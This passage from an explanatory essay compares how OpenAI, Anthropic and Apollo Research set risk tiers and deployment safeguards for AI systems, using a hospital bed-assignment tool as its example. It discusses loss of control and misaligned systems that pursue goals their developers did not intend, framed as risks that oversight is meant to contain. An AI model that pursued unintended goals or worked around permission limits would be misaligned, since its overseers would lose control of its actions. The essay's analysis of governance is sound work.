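Caputo and colleagues suggest two ways to make boundaries less brittle. Developers would classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release, and again if new threats appeared or somebody found a way to make the system more capable. They would also add a safety buffer that put uncertain cases in the higher tier. The buffer would be wider where measurements were less reliable or the risks more severe. For example, if a hospital's stricter duties began at two free beds but its count was often wrong by one, the duties would begin at three instead.

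They also describe two ways to attach duties to a tier. A regulator can require particular safeguards, or set a limit on risk and let the company choose how to stay below it. The second approach would let a hospital replace the second doctor with something cheaper, but only if it could measure how much each safeguard helped. Few hospitals could do that for a rare disaster, so a fixed list of safeguards is probably safer for the crash day.

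### How leading AI developers treat deployment

The companies that build the most advanced models have their own risk thresholds, which concern much larger harms than the bed tool could cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. These companies also have to decide how much a system's risk level depends on what it can do and how much on where people use it.

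OpenAI relies mainly on capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI (2026) says it remains the foundation of the company's approach. The newer framework has three tiers of model capability for each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule it out.

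This resembles a tier fixed at the worst case, which is reasonable for a general-purpose model. With millions of users, somebody is likely to attempt the most dangerous use, so a developer cannot count on that use being rare.

Deployment matters more when OpenAI chooses safeguards, which it adapts to both the model's capability and how the model is released. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". This resembles a conditional certificate, but the conditions protect people only if someone checks that they still hold. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so this risk falls mostly under in-use duties.

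Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives deployment a larger role in one of its thresholds. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy calls its thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds. Those for weapons and automated research mainly concern what a model can do. The threshold for misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, also depends on how much people rely on a system and whether it has extensive access to sensitive assets.

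The same model could therefore cross that threshold inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successors are trained, but not in a job with little access. Anthropic expects that the threshold may later apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings. Its main commitment there is to publish reports every three to six months on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. That schedule can keep up with a gradual increase in reliance on AI but is too slow for an emergency that lasts one night.

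According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified safeguards for each capability level and promised a pause if the company could not put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been crossed or which safeguards will be enough. The new policy is more flexible, but it gives up some of the advance commitment that Caputo and colleagues see as a main benefit of tiers.

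The policy also treats temporary changes more leniently. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards in a report, it promises to track and report noteworthy changes, but it says it should try hard to prevent a significant increase in risk only from "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes. An emergency is likely to produce temporary changes, and a short lapse at the wrong moment can do serious harm.

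Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose relying much more on deployment. Their concern is loss of control over highly advanced systems, and they argue that researchers do not yet understand well enough which capabilities and tendencies would cause it. But decision-makers can already control a system's setting and task, the resources through which it can affect the world, and what it has permission to do with them.

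Suppose the hospital replaced its bed tool with an AI agent that could assign beds itself. Under this approach, the hospital would first decide whether intensive care was a high-stakes setting and whether a mistake could spread to other systems, then whether the agent needed to change bed assignments or only read them. If it needed to change them, the hospital could limit it to ordinary wards and withdraw even that permission when a major incident began. Withdrawing a permission takes minutes, so this would work well as an in-use duty that switches with circumstances. Restricting permissions would do less for the original tool, which only displays a prediction.

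Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider permissions in more critical settings. A hospital could face similar pressure on the night of the crash. With too few staff to assign beds by hand, its managers would have the strongest reason to keep the agent running just when the rule told them to stop it. They would find the rule easier to follow if they had already practised a night without the agent.
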